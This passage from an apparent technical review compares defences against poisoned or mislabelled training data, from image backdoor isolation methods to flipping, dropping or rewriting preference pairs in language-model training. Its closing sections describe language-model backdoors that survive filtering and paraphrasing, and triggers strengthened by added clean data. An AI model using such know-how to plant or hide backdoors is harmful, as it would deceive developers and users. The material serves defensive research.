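|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 100% |
| Delete and retrain from scratch | 86.0% | 11.2% |
| Delete and continue training the backdoored model | 83.6% | 99.1% |
| Relabel with a model trained on the rest | 84.4% | 21.3% |
| Shuffle the labels | 83.8% | 30.2% |
| Soften the labels | 83.2% | 99.8% |

Deletion worked better than relabelling, but only when the model was retrained from scratch. A model that has already learned the backdoor tends to keep it after the poisoned images are removed. Relabelling probably did worse because many of the flagged images were clean and the model that supplied their new labels was only about 86% accurate. When only 1% of the data was flagged, every treatment in the table left attack success at 99.9% or more, because poisoned images still made up 9% of the dataset.

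Studies disagree about how ABL affects clean accuracy. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. But this gain may come from the random crops and flips that Li, Koren and colleagues used with ABL and not with the undefended models. Two later studies found losses of about five points. When the training data was unpoisoned, the original paper reports a loss of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, far less than Xu, Xu and Zhu measured with unpoisoned training data.

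### Isolating fewer clean images

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, use ABL's loss trap only as a starting point. Their method, PIPD, takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean, leaving the rest undecided. It then looks for channels, groups of units inside the network, that respond much more strongly to the first group. For each channel it computes

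largest response in the poisoned group − (average + 3 standard deviations in the clean group)

The method picks the channels with the largest differences, adds up each image's responses in those channels, and splits the whole dataset into two groups by that total. The images judged clean then join the clean group, and the process repeats for eight rounds. A larger clean group gives a more accurate estimate of normal responses, so each round can choose more suitable channels.

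In tests of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PIPD detected an average of 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, compared with 90.6% and 1.07% for ABL. With 5% of the data poisoned, PIPD would wrongly flag about 30 clean images and ABL about 500.

The repetition made a large difference when Chen, Wu and Zhou poisoned 20% of the data:

| Rounds | Patch attack: clean accuracy, attack success | Trojan attack: clean accuracy, attack success |
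|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0%, 99.8% | 90.8%, 56.2% |
| 2 | 94.1%, 0.5% | 94.1%, 13.8% |
| 3 | 94.2%, 0.5% | 94.0%, 1.9% |
| 5 | 94.2%, 0.5% | 94.1%, 1.6% |

Even when 80% of the supposedly poisoned images in the starting group were actually clean, recall stayed above 99.7% and the false positive rate was at most 0.62% in five attacks. PIPD also unlearns more cautiously than ABL, because it stops on each flagged image once the model no longer predicts that image's label. But PIPD assumes that the defender knows the data contain poison. Its final step always splits the dataset in two, so the low false positive rate may not hold when every image is clean.

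HARVEY relies even more on the backdoor being easy to learn, because it flags the images whose labels its deliberately backdoored reference model predicts. It measures this with a reversed form of the usual loss,

C × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the reference model gives to the label and C is a constant. The cutoff is C/2, so HARVEY flags an image when p is above one half, whatever the value of C. The usual loss, −log p, has no upper limit and therefore no natural midpoint. When *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested the usual loss with a cutoff of 5, the rule flagged every image with p above 0.7%. That removed too many clean images, and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 points.

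HARVEY also has to make the reference model unlearn the images that appear clean. Without that step, accuracy was 5 to 13 points lower, because the reference model kept predicting the labels of many clean images. With every step in place, HARVEY caught 99.7% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but about a third of the images it flagged were clean. It lost little accuracy on clean data, while ABL lost 5.2 points in the same tests. Training took about twice as long as without a defence.

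Both methods could fail if the model learns the poison slowly. PIPD might then start with poisoned images in its clean group, and HARVEY's first split could put much of the poison in the half that its reference model unlearns.

### Early stopping, removal and relabelling on tables

*Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) compared early stopping with and without correction. A boosted model is a sum of many small decision trees, each of which reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. Adding more trees has much the same effect as training a network for more epochs.

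The trees learned in the same order as networks do. When 10% of the labels in a dataset of dry bean measurements were wrong, the model at first mostly predicted the true class of the mislabelled beans, then gradually shifted towards their wrong labels. It predicted the true class and the wrong label equally often after about 60 rounds when each class was mislabelled as only one other class, and after about 95 when the errors were spread evenly across the other classes.

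Eisenbürger and colleagues then used four detectors to flag samples after 15 rounds, and either removed or relabelled them. On Covertype, a large dataset of forest types, both treatments lowered the test loss well below that of the uncorrected model. The researchers conclude that early stopping alone is not enough. The results for accuracy are different. The table shows results with 30% wrong labels and early stopping, each given as a range over the four detectors.

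| Dataset | No correction | Relabelling | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 76.9% | 73.7–74.6% | 72.6–74.4% |
| Adult (census records) | 85.9% | 86.0–86.1% | 85.5–86.0% |
| Breast Cancer | 90.4% | 90.4–91.3% | 91.3–93.0% |

Early stopping alone gave the highest accuracy on Covertype. Correction made the model less confident in its mistakes, which lowers the loss, but the model also made more mistakes. Removal and relabelling performed about equally overall. The gain on the breast-cancer data, from 90.4% to 93.0%, is weak evidence because the figures appear to come from a test set of 114 patients, where the difference is only three correct answers. Eisenbürger and colleagues ran each experiment once.

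Inaccurate flags help explain the Covertype result. In the first round, about 58% of one detector's flags fell on wrong labels, and the other detectors did about as well. That is better than the 30% expected by chance, but about four in ten treated samples had been correctly labelled. Covertype also has some very small classes, and correction lowered recall (here, the share of each class that the model finds) from 62% to between 52% and 59%. On the bean data, the lowest loss usually came from treating fewer samples than were mislabelled.

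### Shadow learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server combines their updates and may keep training for as long as new data arrive. Filtering is difficult here because a few poisoned updates get through each round, and over many rounds the model learns the backdoor.

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proposes shadow learning, which trains two models. The main model learns from all participants without any defence, so it probably contains the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, learns only from participants who pass a filter, and stops training early. The system uses the main model's prediction unless that prediction is the attacker's target class, in which case it uses the shadow model's prediction.

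This arrangement limits the accuracy lost to early stopping. The shadow model may be worse on hard samples, but its mistakes affect only inputs that the main model assigns to the target class. With early stopping, the filter only has to remove enough poison for the shadow model to learn the ordinary task before the backdoor. The paper's proof for a simplified case uses the theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak for this step.

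On handwritten characters, with 15% to 45% of participants malicious, shadow learning held attack success to between 0.7% and 5.0%. Every other defence tested left it at 98.7% or more. With shadow learning, attack success was 57% to 74% when the participants had different kinds of data and sent the server only an average over all their samples, instead of one for the target class. The defender also needs to know the target class, or train a filter and a shadow model for each possible target class.

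### Choosing when to stop

The right moment depends on the type of bad data:

| | Stopping too soon | Stopping too late |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Poor accuracy on hard clean samples | The model memorises the wrong labels |
| Slow backdoor | Poor accuracy on hard clean samples | The model learns the backdoor |
| Fast backdoor | Poor accuracy, and the backdoor is often already there | Normal accuracy, with the backdoor |

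For random errors, a defender can choose the moment without any clean labels. Suppose a share ε of the validation labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. A model with true accuracy A then has a measured accuracy of

(1 − ε) × A + ε × (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Accuracy measured on noisy validation labels rises with true accuracy as long as the correct label is still the most common one for each class. With ten classes and 30% wrong labels, measured accuracy rises from 56.7% to 63.3% when true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The measured figures are too low, but apart from chance variation they peak at the same epoch as true accuracy. This does not hold when the label errors are systematic, as George and colleagues found when they tuned filters on noisy validation data.

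Validation accuracy can also help against poison meant to make the whole model worse. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, studied tiny changes to every image in a dataset, which people can use to stop others from training on their pictures. One leading method was seven times less effective when training stopped at epoch 8. When models reached a low training loss sooner on a poison, their test accuracy peaked at a lower level, so early stopping helped less.

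A backdoor gives no such signal, so Wallace and colleagues note that the defender has no good criterion for how early to stop. Shadow learning stops when training accuracy on the target class levels off from one round to the next. The server averages only the highest accuracies that participants report, and needs no clean validation set. When the model learns the backdoor slowly, stopping at this point avoids extra training that would mostly strengthen the attack.

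No stopping rule helps much against a backdoor that the model learns quickly. The defender can still use the early epochs to rank samples, then delete the suspicious ones and retrain from scratch. A defender who doesn't know whether the model will learn the backdoor before or after the clean data can look for both unusually low and unusually high losses, as Xu, Yang and colleagues do using CLIP.

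## Filtering, flipping and rewriting in language-model training data

Language models learn from documents, instructions paired with answers, and preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person or another model preferred. A defender can drop a suspicious pair, or flip or soften its label. Documents and written answers usually have no separate label, because the model learns to predict the text itself, so a defender who wants to correct one has to rewrite it.

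### Why flipping resembles two-class relabelling

Developers often use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers and then guides the training of a language model. Let m be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The reward model's probability for the recorded preference is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and its loss is −log p. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but m measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

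Flipping the preference changes the loss to −log(1 − p), as in two-class relabelling. For a small change, flipping therefore has 1/(1 − p) times the effect of dropping the pair, whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

Some preference pairs have no correct order. If both answers are equally good, flipping the label replaces one arbitrary preference with another, while a 50/50 target trains the model to score them equally. If both are harmful, either order rewards a harmful answer, so dropping the pair is safer.

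### Softening every pair by the same amount

If a share ε of the preferences is wrong, a defender can soften all of them without flagging any. Label smoothing gives the recorded order a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed order a weight of ε. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, instead subtracts the loss for the reversed order:

((1 − ε) × loss for recorded order − ε × loss for reversed order) / (1 − 2ε)

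The average of this formula over random flips equals the loss on the true preferences, because the terms for the wrong order cancel out. The formula divides by zero at ε = 0.5, where the preferences are random and contain no information. According to the guide, most real noise is between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that it approaches 50% in some public datasets.

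A single flip probability ε for the whole dataset suits random errors better than patterned ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped preferences according to answer length and found that when at least 20% were wrong, Dr.DPO, a loss designed for noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO. An attacker's flips would also follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair, which fits patterned errors better if the defender can estimate those probabilities.

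### Finding biased preferences and flipping them

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for preferences that raised a reward model's loss on a small validation set. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human preferences, and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. In the validation pairs, people had preferred the shorter or less sycophantic answer.

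| Planted bias | Chance that a biased pair scores above an unbiased one | False positive rate at 80% recall | Approximate precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 80.0% | 34% | 14% |
| Sycophantic answers | 71.1% | 51% | 6% |

The other scoring methods reached at most 61.6% and 58.5% in the first column. Even so, catching 80% of the planted flips would also mean flagging a third to a half of the other pairs. Min and colleagues therefore flipped only the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. The table shows the retrained model's accuracy in the length test. The last column combines the two groups into the full validation set.

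| Preferences flipped by the defence | People preferred the shorter answer | People preferred the longer answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original data, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points on the first group and fell by 7 on the second. Overall it rose by about two points, but it was below chance (50%) both before and after the flips. The flips mostly shifted the reward model's preference from long answers to short ones. The gain on the first group is probably overstated, because the same pairs were used to choose which preferences to flip.

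In the sycophancy test, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the pairs where people had preferred the less sycophantic answer, and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on the others. Combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, but the two groups together had only 321 pairs.

Min and colleagues also applied the length detector to the original preferences and had people review the 100 most suspicious pairs. The reviewers judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, so flipping all 100 would correct 47 preferences and make 38 correct ones wrong. In a random sample, 13 of 100 pairs were mislabelled, so the detector was useful for choosing pairs to review, but too imprecise for automatic flipping to gain much. The study did not test dropping the pairs.

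### Dropping and flipping the same pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared the two treatments on four preference datasets. In one set of tests, the defence flagged a pair if most, or all, of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. Yeh and Li then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers; higher is better.

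| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority flags dropped | Majority flags flipped | Unanimous flags dropped | Unanimous flags flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

A third detector used GPT-4o to judge the pairs. Across the three detectors and four datasets, dropping suspicious pairs scored higher than flipping them in 10 of 12 comparisons. Dropping scored higher than leaving the data uncleaned in eight comparisons, and flipping did in only two.

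To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and the answers were generic or made up. Flipping the preferences could not fix those pairs, and it mislabelled others that were already correct.

Some of the scores are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs flagged unanimously halved the score, but dropping all those flagged by a majority, including the unanimous ones, raised it by a third. When Yeh and Li dropped the HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels had the least support from a reward model, removing 10% lowered the score from 6.51 to 5.66, but removing 20% left it almost unchanged at 6.53. Small differences between treatments may therefore be due to chance. The benchmark also has no verified preferences, so it cannot measure recall or the false positive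 rate.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found the opposite with more careful checking. People verified some pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models judged more pairs using the verified ones as examples. At every stage, the reward models improved when discarded pairs were added with their preferences flipped. The final model's average benchmark score was 85.8 when trained on 26 million accepted pairs, and 88.6 after adding flipped pairs from a pool of 14 million discarded ones.

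The flipped version had more training data, which may explain part of the gain. But in an earlier test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. The quality of the checking probably explains much of the difference from Yeh and Li's results. Filtering with language models alone raised the Skywork reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

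### Choosing a treatment for each pair

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair's influence among three treatments during training: keep the preference, flip it, or treat the answers as tied. They take the margin m, subtract its recent average and divide by its recent standard deviation to get z. The method then computes three scores,

keep = a + z/τ, flip = b − z/τ, tie = c − |z|/τ′

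where a, b and c are starting preferences and τ and τ′ control how strongly z matters. It raises e to each score and rescales the results to add up to one. With equal starting preferences and both τ and τ′ at 1, a pair with z = −1.5 would get 91% flip and 4.5% for each of the others. A pair with z = 0 would be split equally, and the method would then fall back on ordinary DPO.

Because z measures each pair against the average, the method favours flipping some pairs even if every preference is correct. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the preferences, the method gave 26.5% of the total weight to flipping. Some of that weight may reflect errors already in the data, but some probably fell on correct preferences.

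The method limits this over-correction by starting with ordinary DPO and then applying only confident corrections. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter model did with different parts of the method removed. A win rate of 50% means the model did as well as one trained with ordinary DPO.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Keep, flip and tie | 59.0% |
| No tie treatment | 57.6% |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
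| No flipping | 51.6% |
| No delay or confidence check | 48.9% |

Flipping contributed most of the gain, but only when combined with the delay and the confidence check. The comparison favours the full method because it averages results from the four test sets where that method showed the clearest benefit. On two others, the full method lost to ordinary DPO, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%.

Cho and colleagues also compared the method with label smoothing and with ROPO, which combines filtering with a loss designed for noise. Label smoothing, which softens every preference, did slightly worse than leaving them all unchanged. Its win rate, averaged over seven test sets, was about 46% with each of three language models. ROPO's averages were 51%, 60% and 59%, and the full method's were 54%, 59% and 63%. ROPO was less reliable on other datasets, where its win rate fell as low as 12.7%.

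### When annotators really disagree

Flipping assumes that one answer is better, but people can prefer different answers for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs that had split annotators and found that the disagreements were often about length, format, taste and whether the model should refuse a request.

When annotators disagree about a pair, a detector may flag the minority's choices as errors. Flipping or dropping those choices leaves only votes for the majority's answer, so the reward model becomes overconfident, as with the blurry pictures of cats and dogs. Dropping every vote on the pair avoids this but removes the evidence that people disagree. *Omni-Reward*, a 2025 benchmark, dropped the 15% of its samples on which annotators reached no consensus.

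*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority labels to separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones were similarly overconfident about posts on which annotators had disagreed. The study proposes that reward models have the same problem, but did not test them. Majority voting also under-represented some social groups in earlier work cited by *Hidden Consensus* (2026), and Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority views.

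A defender therefore needs to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreements caused by inattention or unclear instructions, and recording those that come from people's beliefs and experience. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each annotator's choice instead of a single merged label. Without those records, the two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. In Cho and colleagues' test on pairs with several human judgements, the average tie weight was 8.1% when annotators agreed, 9.0% when they diverged and 10.0% when most called the pair a tie.

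### Dropping or rewriting text

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, filtering out high-loss training samples weakened the attack but also somewhat reduced accuracy. The filter's false positive rate was about 5%.

Rewriting would keep the prompts that this filter deletes. The poisoned answer in that attack was the single word "positive", so rewriting it would amount to relabelling. A longer answer has many acceptable replacements, and the result depends on the model that writes the new one. A false alarm may improve the data if the model writes better answers than the original author, but it can introduce an error into a correct sample if the model makes mistakes. Rewriting a document may also remove a rare fact that appears nowhere else in the collection.

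Rewriting can also repair preference pairs that flipping cannot. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes a reward model for answers about images. Its developers first discarded duplicates and ambiguous pairs. They then had GPT-4o write a new preferred answer wherever the existing one had a low score or scored almost the same as the rejected answer. This gives the pair a clearer winner, but if GPT-4o writes many of the winning answers and few of the losing ones, the reward model could learn to favour GPT-4o's style.

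To compare dropping with rewriting fairly, a defender would apply both to the same flagged text and train a model on each version. The tests should measure the targeted behaviour and general ability separately, since a rewrite can preserve one while damaging the other. Applying both methods to unpoisoned text would show how much false alarms harm the model.

Neither treatment is a complete defence: Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found poisoning that survived both filtering and paraphrasing.

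### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen poisoning in small models, although defenders usually expect it to dilute the poison. Poisoned examples that had little effect on their own created a hidden backdoor once the researchers added similar clean examples.

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the trigger produced the attacker's class in 9.8% of tests on digits the attacker had never poisoned. That rose to 60.5% with added clean data, while digits without the trigger almost never produced that class. In a language model, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under a trigger prompt but stayed near the untrained model's level under an ordinary prompt.

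Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to the one for the patched horse. If every example of a task contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can associate the behaviour with the task instead of the trigger. When the data also includes clean examples of the same task, the trigger predicts the behaviour better than the task does.

This makes it risky to judge a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone. The backdoor may appear only after the defender mixes the batch with other data. Partial cleaning could have a similar effect. If a rewriting program removes both the trigger and the bad behaviour from most but not all of the poisoned examples, the rewritten examples could supply the missing contrast. Correcting the behaviour while leaving the trigger in place should work better, as with the relabelled patched horse.

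Clarke and colleagues' main experiments do not test relabelling or rewriting, so these consequences for cleaning are inferences. They also used small language models, with about four and eight billion parameters. In their main test, the backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so removing enough of them should still help. A defender can check this by training on the final mixture and testing the model with and without any unusual feature that the flagged examples share.
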